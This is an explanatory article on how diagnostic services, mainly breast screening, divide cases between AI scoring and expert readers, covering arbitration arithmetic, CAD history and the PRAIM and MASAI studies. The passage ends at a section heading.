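# Dividing diagnostic work between automated screening and expert review

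## Ways to divide cases between machine and expert

Diagnostic services use images, cell samples, blood tests or accounts of symptoms to judge whether a person is likely to have a disease. Computer systems can now score much of this material. A service that adopts such a system (the machine) must decide which cases it handles, which still go to a clinician or other qualified reader (the expert), and whose judgement stands when the two disagree. The largest studies of these choices come from breast screening, where large numbers of mostly healthy women undergo the same procedure and most European programmes already have two experts read every examination.

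### One mammogram through a double-reading service

When a woman of 59 attends a routine breast screen in England, a mammographer takes X-ray images and notes any symptom she reports. An expert compares the images with her earlier ones and records an opinion, and a second expert then reads the same images. *Breast screening: guidance for image reading* (2024), the programme's guidance, requires this double reading but lets each service choose whether the software hides the first opinion from the second reader. If neither expert sees anything suspicious, she should have her result within two weeks and her next invitation in three years. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration by a third reader or a small panel. Some centres also arbitrate cases that both readers want to recall, to limit how many women they call back for further tests.

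Norway uses a variant in which each reader scores each breast from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more from either reader sends the case to a consensus meeting. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) report in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that in 2024, 7.2% of examinations went to these meetings, the programme recalled 3.2% of women, and screening detected cancer in 0.63%. The median first reading took 25 seconds.

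Follow-up makes it possible to measure how accurate such decisions are. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined the records of 382,490 English women whose second reader could not see the first reader's opinion. Of these women, 4,123 had cancer found at the screen or in the three years after it. Prevalence, the share of the people examined who have the disease, was about 1.1%. The service had recalled 3,399 of the women with cancer, a sensitivity of 82.4%. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who were not recalled, was 96.9%. Predictive values group the women by result instead of by disease: 22.4% of those recalled had cancer (the positive predictive value), and 99.8% of those not recalled did not (the negative predictive value).

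The other 724 women with cancer had interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal result but before the next screen is due. Some were visible on the images and others grew afterwards, so measured sensitivity depends on how long and how completely a service follows people up. The negative predictive value needs even more careful interpretation, because at this prevalence a service that recalled nobody would still reach 98.9%.

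A machine usually produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which "normal" becomes "suspicious". A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, pooled results for Transpara, a commercial system that scores mammograms from 1 to 10. Raising its threshold from 3 to 9 cut the false-positive proportion from 71.8% to 10.8% and raised the false-negative proportion from 0.02% to 0.12%. The false-negative figures are small because so few women have cancer. Accuracy claims for a machine mean little without the threshold. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, researchers set it so that the machine matched the first reader's specificity of 97.6%. The machine's sensitivity was then almost the same as the reader's, at 68.3% against 68.6%.

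### The arrangements

| Arrangement | Who sees the case | Who can overrule whom | Error that goes unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice shown during reading | An expert sees every case with the machine's marks on the screen | The expert can overrule the machine, which has no vote | A machine error that the expert adopts; a cancer that both miss |
| Safety net after reading | An expert reads every case alone; the machine responds only to a "normal" verdict on a suspicious case | The expert can keep or change the verdict | A cancer that both miss; the expert's false alarms |
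| Machine as one of two readers | One expert and the machine see every case; another expert sees disagreements | The arbiter can overrule either | A cancer that both miss |
| Machine choosing one or two expert readings | At least one expert sees every case | Experts decide the result; nobody routinely reviews the choice of a single reading | The lone expert's miss in a low-scoring case |
| Reordering the queue | An expert sees every case, in an order that the machine sets | The expert can overrule the machine | Delay to a serious case with a low rank |
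| Rule-out | An expert sees only cases above the threshold | The expert can overrule a "suspicious" score; nobody can overrule a "normal" one | A cancer below the threshold |
| Deferral | An expert sees only the cases that the machine passes on | The expert decides those; nobody reviews the rest | A confident machine error |

Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, found all of these arrangements except the safety net and the reordered queue among 13 studies of about a million screens, five in total. Real protocols often combine arrangements. In the Swedish MASAI trial, for instance, the machine's score determined whether one expert or two read a case, and readers also saw the machine's marks on higher-scoring cases.

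Advice and the safety net differ in timing. An expert who reads with the machine's marks in view may follow a wrong one despite contrary evidence, which is known as automation bias. Under a safety net, the expert has already reached a verdict, so the machine can only prompt a second look. A Hungarian service tried something close to this, using the machine to check examinations after ordinary double reading and pick out cases that the readers had not recalled. Cancer detection rose by 5–13% in relative terms, with a modest rise in recalls, according to Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) in *ESR Essentials*, the practice recommendations of the European Society of Breast Imaging. Those recommendations treat the machine as an optional aid whose findings a radiologist may overrule without giving a reason in the report.

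The word "triage" causes confusion because people use it for both reordering and rule-out. Reordering affects only how soon an expert reads a case. If the machine ranks a cancer last, an expert still reads the images and has about the usual chance of seeing it. The harm is a delay, which could be grave for a bleed in the brain and is probably slight for a screening mammogram. Rule-out changes whether an expert reads the case at all. If the machine rules out the same cancer, the woman gets a normal result, and the mistake is found only when she develops symptoms or comes to her next screen. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, point out that this matters most in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram and a ruled-out case may have no human reader. A European programme could drop one of its two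 readings and keep the other.

Deferral goes further than rule-out when the machine also recalls people by itself. In the version that Sossavi and colleagues call decision-referral, the machine closes the lowest-scoring cases, recalls the highest-scoring ones and refers the rest to experts. A more elaborate rule can be trained on past cases to predict whether the expert or the machine is more likely to be right. Wrongly closing a case is more dangerous than recalling someone needlessly, because no expert then reviews the decision. A needless recall causes a woman worry and further tests, but an expert at the assessment clinic will correct it.

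### Two opinions, one decision

A service that gets two opinions on a case needs a rule for combining them. In an example population of 10,000 people, 60 have cancer. An expert with 75% sensitivity and 95% specificity would find 45 of the cancers and recall 497 of the 9,940 healthy people. A machine with 80% sensitivity and 94% specificity would find 48 and flag 596 healthy people. Only 45 of the 542 people the expert recalls have cancer, a positive predictive value of 8.3%, because healthy people far outnumber the sick. In a clinic where 600 of 10,000 patients had cancer, the same expert's positive predictive value would be 49%.

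A service could recall anyone whom either reader flags, which statisticians call "believe the positive", or only people whom both flag, "believe the negative". Assume first that the errors are independent, so the machine is equally likely to miss a cancer whether or not the expert missed it. Both then miss 0.25 × 0.20 = 5% of cancers, or three people, and both flag 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.3% of healthy people, about 30. If the machine's 12 missed cancers are instead all among the expert's 15, and the false alarms remain independent, both miss 12 cancers and still flag about 30 healthy people.

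| Rule | Cancers found | Cancers missed | Healthy people recalled | Total recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 45 | 15 | 497 | 542 |
| Machine alone | 48 | 12 | 596 | 644 |
| Either flags, independent errors | 57 | 3 | 1,064 | 1,121 |
| Both flag, independent errors | 36 | 24 | 30 | 66 |
| Either flags, same cancers missed | 48 | 12 | 1,064 | 1,112 |
| Both flag, same cancers missed | 45 | 15 | 30 | 75 |

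If the machine and the expert make independent errors, recalling patients flagged by either one finds 12 more cancers than the expert alone, with 567 more false alarms. If they miss the same cancers, it finds three more, with nearly the same number of added false alarms. If their false alarms also overlapped completely, recalling when either flags would give exactly the machine's results and recalling only when both flag would give exactly the expert's, so the second opinion would add nothing.

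Rule-out follows the "both flag" rule, since a patient is recalled only if the machine flags the case and an expert then agrees. At the threshold used here, it would find only 36 of the 60 cancers if errors were independent, and it could never find more than the 48 that the machine flags. A service that uses the machine to close cases therefore needs a much lower threshold than one that uses it as a second reader.

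Overlap lowers the number of cancers caught under "either flags" from 57 to 48 but raises it under "both flag" from 36 to 45. Mastrianni and colleagues prove a general form of this for several families of statistical model, measuring performance by the area under the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as a threshold moves. For rule-out, that area grows as the two readers' scores become more correlated on diseased cases and less correlated on healthy ones; for "either flags" the directions reverse. A machine that misses the same cancers as the expert is therefore a poor second check, but it does fairly little harm when used for rule-out, because the cancers it wrongly closes are mostly ones the expert would have missed anyway. Those cancers still go undetected, so the harm is small only in comparison with the service as it was.

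### How far errors overlap

Human readers' decisions are not independent, though it is convenient to assume they are. In the English data, the first reader recalled 5.09% of women and the blinded second reader 4.73%. If these decisions had been unrelated, the two would have disagreed on about 9.3% of women, but they disagreed on only 3.57%. Correct agreement about real cancers can explain only a small part of that gap, because only about 1% of the women had cancer. The rest must come largely from healthy breasts that look suspicious to any trained reader.

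Machines miss some of the same cancers that experts miss. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* gives a rough test of this from Norway. With the threshold set to flag the top-scoring 10% of examinations, the machine flagged 92.8% of the cancers that experts had found at screening but only 38.2% of interval cancers. If the machine's errors were independent of the experts' errors, the two rates would have been similar. The comparison somewhat overstates the overlap, since some interval cancers had not yet appeared at screening. The 38.2% is still the main reason to hope that a machine could add something to a reading by two experts.

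A Danish study, *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, also found that a machine tuned to match the first reader's overall accuracy detected different cancers. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 cancers that a machine had missed with 11 that human readers had missed. The median size was 9 mm for the cancers the machine missed and 21 mm for those the human readers missed. The study included only cases on which human and machine disagreed, so it cannot show how many cancers both miss.

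Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that before a hospital adopts a language model as a diagnostic check, it measure how often the model and a clinician are both wrong on the same cases. Each would separately diagnose a set of the hospital's own cases. In their worked example, the clinician errs on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases. In the example both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, so the hospital could not treat the model as an independent check. They suggest refusing a model if the rate of joint errors exceeds, say, 1.2 times the rate expected under independence.

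Such a test needs a very large sample. By their calculation, a truly independent pair would pass it in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and in 60% of audits with 20,000. Testing is even harder in screening, where the arithmetic above predicts only three jointly missed cancers in 10,000 people if the pair is independent. A service would probably need years of records to tell three from six.

Readers can also lose their independence when they see each other's answers. Cooper and colleagues estimate that when the first reader recalled a woman at her first screen, the second reader also recalled her 69.8% of the time if blinded to the first decision and 74.7% if not. They cannot rule out that other differences between the centres that blind and those that do not explain the gap. Machines may also conform to an earlier answer. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a language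 model listed all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second and 3% when it answered first. Although this was an after-the-fact analysis of 58 cases, the difference is large.

### Why services add arbitration

Neither simple rule is attractive. If the two readers' errors are independent, recalling everyone flagged by either reader brings back more than 1,000 healthy people, and recalling only those flagged by both misses 24 cancers. Arbitration sends only the disagreements to a further expert. In the example, these are 21 people with cancer and 1,034 without. If the arbiter judged them as accurately as the expert judges ordinary cases, the service would find about 52 cancers and recall 82 healthy people, better on both counts than the expert alone. This estimate is optimistic because disputed cases are harder than ordinary ones. Arbitration also cannot recover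 a cancer that both readers passed as normal, because the arbiter sees only disagreements. When the readers miss the same cancers, even a perfect arbiter leaves 12 unfound.

English results follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed the records of 805,206 women. The first reader recalled 4.76% and the two readers between them 6.19%. Arbitration reduced recalls to 4.08%, below the first reader's rate. Of the cancers detected, 8.9% were flagged only by the second reader. These cancers were smaller and more often confined to the milk ducts, and researchers disagree about how much women benefit from the detection of such cancers. In the southern Netherlands, Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, found that a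 second reader raised detection from 6.2 to 7.0 per 1,000 and recalls from 3.0% to 3.6%. They contrast their programme with others that arbitrate disagreements.

Replacing the second reader with a machine can change how much arbitration a service needs. The machine may raise false alarms for different women than the expert does, and each disagreement goes to the arbiter. In two of the simulations that Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, replacing the second expert halved the number of first-stage readings but multiplied arbitrations nearly fourfold. The increase is not inevitable and depends heavily on the machine's threshold; in a Swedish trial of a similar design, arbitrations fell by 21%. Removing the arbiter does not solve the problem. One German simulation recalled every woman flagged by either the machine or a single radiologist, which raised recalls from 13.4% to as much as 25.5% without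 finding any more cancers.

People who accept this arithmetic still draw four different conclusions. Some want an expert to decide every case, with the machine as an adviser at most. A second group would let the machine replace some expert readings, and a third would go further and let it close low-risk cases alone. A fourth would use a learned rule to assign each case to whichever of the two is more likely to judge it correctly. They disagree about whether experts catch the machine's errors, whether experts overrule it when it is right, whether the cases it clears stay safe when conditions change, how dividing the work affects the experts, and who is responsible for a case that no expert saw.

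## The case for an expert deciding every case

The most cautious of the four positions is also the closest to current practice. An expert examines and decides every case. The machine's output may inform the decision, but it never closes a case or counts as a vote. Schiaffino and colleagues take roughly this position for the European Society of Breast Imaging. They hold that the radiologist has final responsibility for the interpretation unless a service uses the machine as a standalone reader. They keep the machine optional because, when they wrote in August 2025, the large Swedish trials had not yet published long-term outcomes, so nobody could say whether women fare better when a machine helps to read their mammograms. The society would strongly recommend only tools that services have adopted and continue to monitor, which is the last of the World Health Organization's four phases of evidence,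 and by that standard it could not strongly recommend any.

This position is provisional. The same document accepts that a machine could at least partly replace one of two readers, provided that the service closely monitors recalls, biopsies and cancers found. Those who want to keep an expert on every case for longer need arguments that would still hold if trial results improved.

One argument is that the expert knows more about the patient than the machine does. Radiologists routinely compare a mammogram with earlier ones, as *The Impact of Prior Mammograms on the Diagnostic Performance of Radiologists* describes, and a shadow that has not changed in six years is less worrying than one that has appeared since the last screen. They may also know about a lump, an operation or a family history. Some machines now score earlier images too, which reduces this advantage, but a score based only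 on images still leaves out what the patient told the mammographer.

Supporters also argue that an expert will notice when a machine fails in an unfamiliar way. Machines lose accuracy on material unlike their training data. Schiaffino and colleagues cite a system for ordinary digital mammograms that became less sensitive on synthetic ones, which a computer assembles from a three-dimensional scan. They also cite a model for breast MRI whose area under the ROC curve fell from 0.84 on a balanced set of cases to 0.72 on data resembling real screening. Supporters assume that an expert would notice such a decline during a day's reading, and experiments on over-reliance have tested that assumption. Finally, an expert who decides a case can explain the decision and answer for it, which some legal duties of oversight presuppose.

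### Which of them goes first

An expert who decides every case can see the machine's marks from the start or, as under a safety net, decide before the machine responds. Seeing the marks first can draw the expert's attention to a faint abnormality and shorten the reading. But it also risks automation bias, and the expert may pay too little attention to unmarked areas.

Running the automated check after the expert's verdict keeps the expert's opinion independent, but it saves no time on the first look and adds time for each alert. The expert must also be willing to reverse their decision. Whether the software runs before or after the expert, much depends on how many of its warnings are worth the expert's attention.

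### Computer-aided detection in the United States

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography in 1998, long before the current systems existed. The software marked suspicious spots on the image, and the radiologist judged them. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test-set study, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had interval cancers. With CAD, they identified the cancer in 42.1% of readings, up from 32.2% without it, but they also recalled women without cancer in 23.9% of readings, up from 16.9%.

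Computer-aided detection (CAD) software spread before anyone had studied it on a large scale in ordinary practice. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015), radiologists used CAD for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, raised its payment for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients.

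The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday use appeared in 2007. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women at 43 facilities in three states. *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), summarizes their findings. Seven facilities adopted CAD between 1998 and 2002, so the researchers could compare results at those facilities before and after the change, and with results at the 36 that never adopted it. After the seven adopted CAD, their specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by a fifth. The detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened after the change had cancer, too few to rule out chance. Across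 all 43 facilities, the area under the ROC curve was 0.871 with CAD and 0.919 without it. The researchers estimated 156 unnecessary recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional cancer found.

Much of the trouble came from the number of marks. NIH noted that a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer that CAD marked.

Fenton, Abraham and colleagues later extended the work to more than 1.6 million film mammograms, taken from 684,956 women between 1998 and 2006. They found less harm than before, but again no benefit. At centres that adopted CAD, specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4% and the recall rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, while sensitivity did not change, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

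These studies used film, and the radiologists may still have been learning to use CAD. Lehman and colleagues addressed both limitations by studying 625,625 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists from 2003 to 2009, 495,818 with CAD and 129,807 without. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without; specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way, though with CAD more of these were ductal carcinoma in situ, cancer still confined to the milk ducts. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the results.

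Of the radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without CAD, and comparing their own results removes differences in skill between users and non-users. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with CAD and 89.6% without. Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this subgroup, whose members read only 45,990 of their 383,562 mammograms without CAD and may have used CAD on the harder ones. But they also point to a plausible mechanism. In an earlier experiment, radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if CAD had failed to mark it.

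A randomised English trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), was more favourable to CAD. One reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers, and two readers found 199. The single reader recalled 3.9% of women and the pair 3.4%. The American studies tested whether CAD improved a lone reader's performance, while the English trial tested whether it could replace a second reader, so the results do not directly contradict each other. They are still hard to reconcile, because a second reader normally improves on the results of one. Lehman and colleagues suggest that CAD might do better if radiologists were properly trained to use it, which could partly explain the difference.

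This history is a problem for the view that an expert should decide every case, because it shows that the right to overrule a machine is not enough to make its advice useful. American radiologists were free to reject any mark the software made, and accuracy in everyday practice still did not improve.

### Whether newer systems are different

The usual reply is that CAD was not good enough. Few people now defend the old software. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*, a review, describes how early enthusiasm faded as it became clear that CAD added little or nothing to diagnostic performance. Any gain in sensitivity typically came with more false alarms. Newer systems learn from very large collections of images, and their results are better. Schiaffino and colleagues cite an experiment in which one raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from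 77% to 79%, with almost no change in reading time.

These gains are modest, however, and come from selected cases read under test conditions, where CAD had also looked promising. The same recommendations describe a review of 16 studies in which machines working alone clearly outperformed radiologists in reader experiments, with an area under the curve of 0.87 against 0.81 on digital mammograms. Machines performed about as well as radiologists when compared with the original readings of consecutive screening cases. The newer systems are probably "far more accurate than CAD", but that does not establish whether they improve an expert's decisions in a working service. The most extensive evidence on this comes from a German study.

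### PRAIM

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, which ran in the German screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. At 12 sites, 119 radiologists read the images of the 461,818 women analysed. Two radiologists read every examination. At least one of them used the AI software for 260,739 of the women, and neither did for the other 201,079. In both groups, if either reader found an examination suspicious, the two readers and a head radiologist discussed the case at a conference and decided whether to recall the woman.

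Before anyone read a case, the software, Vara MG, tagged the least suspicious 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the radiologists' worklist. A separate model in the software picked out the most suspicious 1.5%, but radiologists saw an alert only after judging one of these examinations unsuspicious. The alert outlined the region of concern, and the radiologist then had to keep or change the verdict. The remaining examinations, about two in five, received no tag and could not trigger an alert.

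In the group with software, 3,959 examinations met the threshold for an alert, and radiologists saw 2,233 alerts. They accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, 142 of them invasive, or one cancer for about every 11 alerts seen. Lehman and colleagues had calculated that, even on the most optimistic assumptions, CAD would produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each extra cancer. Better models explain part of this difference, and so does the design, because the safety net interrupted radiologists on fewer than 1% of examinations.

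Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, since each alert was triggered by one reader's verdict and the other reader could have flagged the same woman. But 204 cancers among 260,739 women is 0.8 per 1,000, which fits well with the adjusted difference between the groups.

| Outcome per 1,000 women | With software | Without software | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) | Simulation: normal-tagged cases unread |
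|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7% to +30.8%) | 6.7 |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3% to +21.3%) | Not reported |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6% to +116.8%) | Not reported |
| Women recalled | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5% to +1.7%) | 32.6 |
| Biopsies | 10.4 | 9.6 | +8.2% (−0.4% to +17.6%) | 10.1 |

More than half of the additional cancers were in situ. Some would have become invasive, and finding those early may have spared women harsher treatment, but others would never have caused harm, so treating them brought no benefit. Follow-up lasted at least 200 days, which was long enough to confirm diagnoses after a recall but too short to count interval cancers. Eisemann and colleagues expected to need two to three years of follow-up to learn whether earlier detection reduced interval cancers and whether radiologists had been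 right to reject more than half of the alerts.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

PRAIM did not assign women to groups at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software, and the "normal" tags visible in the worklist influenced that choice. Some radiologists read the normal-tagged cases quickly in the new viewer and then returned to their old one for the rest. They did so because the new viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because conferences ran more smoothly if everyone had marked the images in the same program. This switching moved examinations with a higher chance of cancer into the comparison group.

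The researchers learned of this during data collection and changed their analysis plan. They simulated the bias, tried several statistical methods on it, and kept the only one that gave unbiased results with enough statistical power. This method, overlap weighting, first estimates how likely radiologists were to read each examination with the software. The researchers based this estimate on which radiologists read the examination and whether it had a "normal" tag. The method then gives the most weight to examinations that were about as likely to be read with the software as without it.

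Suppose a pair of readers used the software for 900 of 1,000 normal-tagged examinations. The estimated chance of software use is 0.9, so each examination read with the software gets a weight of 0.1 and each of the other 100 gets 0.9. Each set then has a total weight of 90. A pair that split its 1,000 cases evenly would contribute 250 to each side. The weighted groups therefore match on reader pair and tag, and the result depends most on radiologists who often read both with and without the software.

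Before adjustment, the detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 with the software and 6.0 without it, and the recall rates were 44.5 and 38.4 per 1,000. After adjustment, the gap in detection was wider and recalls were no longer higher with the software, presumably because the reader pairs who favoured it also tended to recall more women. Anyone who cites PRAIM to claim that the software finds more cancers without more recalls is therefore relying on the statistical model for the part about recalls.

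Several checks support the model. Adding age, breast density and screening round left the estimate at 17.6%, and adjusting for individual readers instead of pairs gave 19.0%. A placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the method works, gave 0.8%, but its confidence interval ran from −9.9% to +11.6%, so it could have missed a moderate bias. A "normal" tag is also a crude measure of how suspicious a case looks. If radiologists moved the most worrying of the untagged cases to their old viewer, the adjustment would have missed it, though this bias would make the software look worse than it was. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the manufacturer. PRAIM is strong observational evidence that experts can use a well-designed safety net to find more cancers, but a randomised trial of the same arrangement would give much better evidence about recalls.

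### What the experts added to "normal" cases

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination with a "normal" tag, 30 seconds on an untagged one and 99 seconds on one with an alert. The means were 39 seconds for normal-tagged examinations and 67 for the others. These figures do not show how much time the software saved, because the study could not measure reading times without it and easy cases would take less time in any system.

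PRAIM gives an unusually direct measure of what a service gains by having experts read cases that a machine classifies as normal. In the group with software, two experts read each of 154,891 such examinations. They sent 8,032 to conference and recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. This is one cancer for roughly every 15,500 readings. There were about 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with seven in the group as a whole.

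Eisemann and colleagues then simulated a service in which nobody read the normal-tagged cases. The 20 cancers would have gone undetected, but detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software. Recalls would have fallen by 15.0% and readings by 56.7%. They assumed that radiologists would read the remaining cases as they did in the study, and they could not count cancers in the normal-tagged group that the experts also missed. Even so, the study that best supports having an expert decide every case also provides an estimate of the drawbacks.

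The experts' 20 cancers may understate what they could have found without the software's "normal" tag. In the comparison group, where radiologists read without the software's viewer, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the software had classed as normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. With the software they found 1.3 per 10,000. These are raw counts of very few cancers, and the radiologists' choice of viewer could explain the difference. But the tag could also have made them look less carefully, and the researchers themselves suggest that the tags may reduce false alarms through automation bias. If so, a service that pays for an expert to read every case gets less than a full expert reading.

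### Language models that check or draft

The two orders of work also appear in general medicine, where language models now handle written records and conversations. At Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics in Nairobi, clinicians work first. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship, provide most of the care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, which checks clinicians' work during a visit. When a clinician completes a key part of the electronic record, such as the history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the system sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. A green response requires no action, and the clinician may open or ignore a yellow one. A red response, for a serious safety concern, opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing,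 though the clinician can still reject the advice.

Penda reached this design by trial and error. An earlier version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct suggestions. The developers then tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Red alerts about incomplete histories also appeared too often, so the developers had to relax the threshold for them.

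The evaluation covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians used the tool and others did not. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool, or about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. The share of visits that initially drew a red response fell from 45% to 35% over the study, so clinicians may have been learning from the alerts. Patients' reports showed no clear benefit: 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewers judged written records, so fuller notes could account for some of the improvement. Korom and colleagues include staff of both Penda and OpenAI, so an outside evaluation would be stronger evidence.

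*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's guardrailed AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that interviews patients by text but gives them no diagnosis until a physician has approved one. During the interview, AMIE forms a list of possible diagnoses and asks further questions to distinguish between them. A second component checks each reply and removes any individual medical advice. The system then drafts a clinical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, along with a message to the patient. A primary-care physician reads the drafts beside the full transcript, edits them where necessary, and either approves the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

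Vedadi and colleagues tested AMIE in 60 scenarios with actors instead of real patients. They compared it with two groups of clinicians, one of early-career physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who did the same job and were also barred from giving advice. AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the final decisions after a physician's review were also better. Physicians spent less time reviewing its work than full consultations had taken in earlier research. As the researchers acknowledge, the comparison probably underestimates the clinicians, because few of them normally take a history without being allowed to give advice.

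AMIE meets the formal requirement that an expert decide every case, but it weakens one of the main arguments for that requirement. The physician who approves the diagnosis has not met the patient and knows only what AMIE asked about. One note from the study did not mention that the patient might need hospital care. The physician could correct that by editing the plan or arranging a consultation, but would first have to notice the omission in an otherwise complete draft.

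## The case for letting the machine replace some expert readings

In PRAIM, two experts read each "normal" examination and found very few cancers in this group. People who hold the second position would drop one of those two readings. An expert would still read every woman's images and experts would still decide every recall, but a second expert would read only the cases that the machine flags as raised risk. In another version, the machine replaces the second reader, and further experts review the cases where its result differs from the first reader's.

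Supporters argue that a second reading usually adds little. A meta-analysis that Lång (2023) cites suggested that double reading finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one for about every 2,300 extra readings. Most of those extra readings go to women at very low risk. In the Norwegian study of a million examinations, the 90% with the lowest machine scores accounted for only about 7% of the cancers found at screening. Breast radiologists are scarce in many countries, and supporters would rather they spent the time on women who need further tests.

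Old records cannot show how a radiologist reads when no colleague will check the case. Swedish researchers tested that in a randomised trial.

### MASAI, step by step

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) enrolled women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (2025). Of 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined to take part. After the radiographer had taken the images, software in the hospital's image archive randomly assigned each of the other 105,934 to standard double reading or to reading supported by the machine. Neither the woman nor the radiographer knew which group she was in. The radiologists did know, and they rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read.

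In the machine group, Transpara scored each examination. The manufacturer had calibrated the system to put about a tenth of examinations at each of its ten scores. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. Only 7.2% scored 10 in practice, so more than nine in ten women had a single reading. A further 0.7% received no score, mostly because the software failed, and under the protocol these went to ordinary double reading.

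Radiologists could see the score from the start, in their worklist and beside the images. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots. These marks were hidden at first, and radiologists had instructions to switch them on at the end of the reading. Transpara separately flagged roughly the top 1% of examinations, and radiologists were supposed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of the women flagged. In either group, radiologists could take difficult cases to a two-person consensus meeting.

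| Outcome | With the machine | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | – |
| Expert readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% | 1.08 (0.99 to 1.17) |
| Healthy women recalled | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
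| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | p = 0.88 |

Radiologists held consensus meetings at almost the same rate in both groups, with 2,023 in the machine group and 1,958 in the control group, so the work did not simply shift from readings to meetings. The 44% cut in readings means a smaller cut in hours, because the readings that disappear are mostly quick ones.

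Detection rose by 29%, from 262 cancers to 338. The machine group had 83 more recalls than the control group and 76 more cancers detected, so it had seven more false alarms among 53,000 women. Of the additional cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes, and screening is meant to find such cancers. However, the largest increase by grade was in the slowest-growing invasive tumours (100 against 67). Detection of low-grade in situ cancers, the in situ kind least likely ever to cause harm, did not increase. Radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with the machine (31) than without it (40). This difference could easily be chance, but it deserves watching because lobular cancers are often faint on a mammogram.

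### The interval cancers

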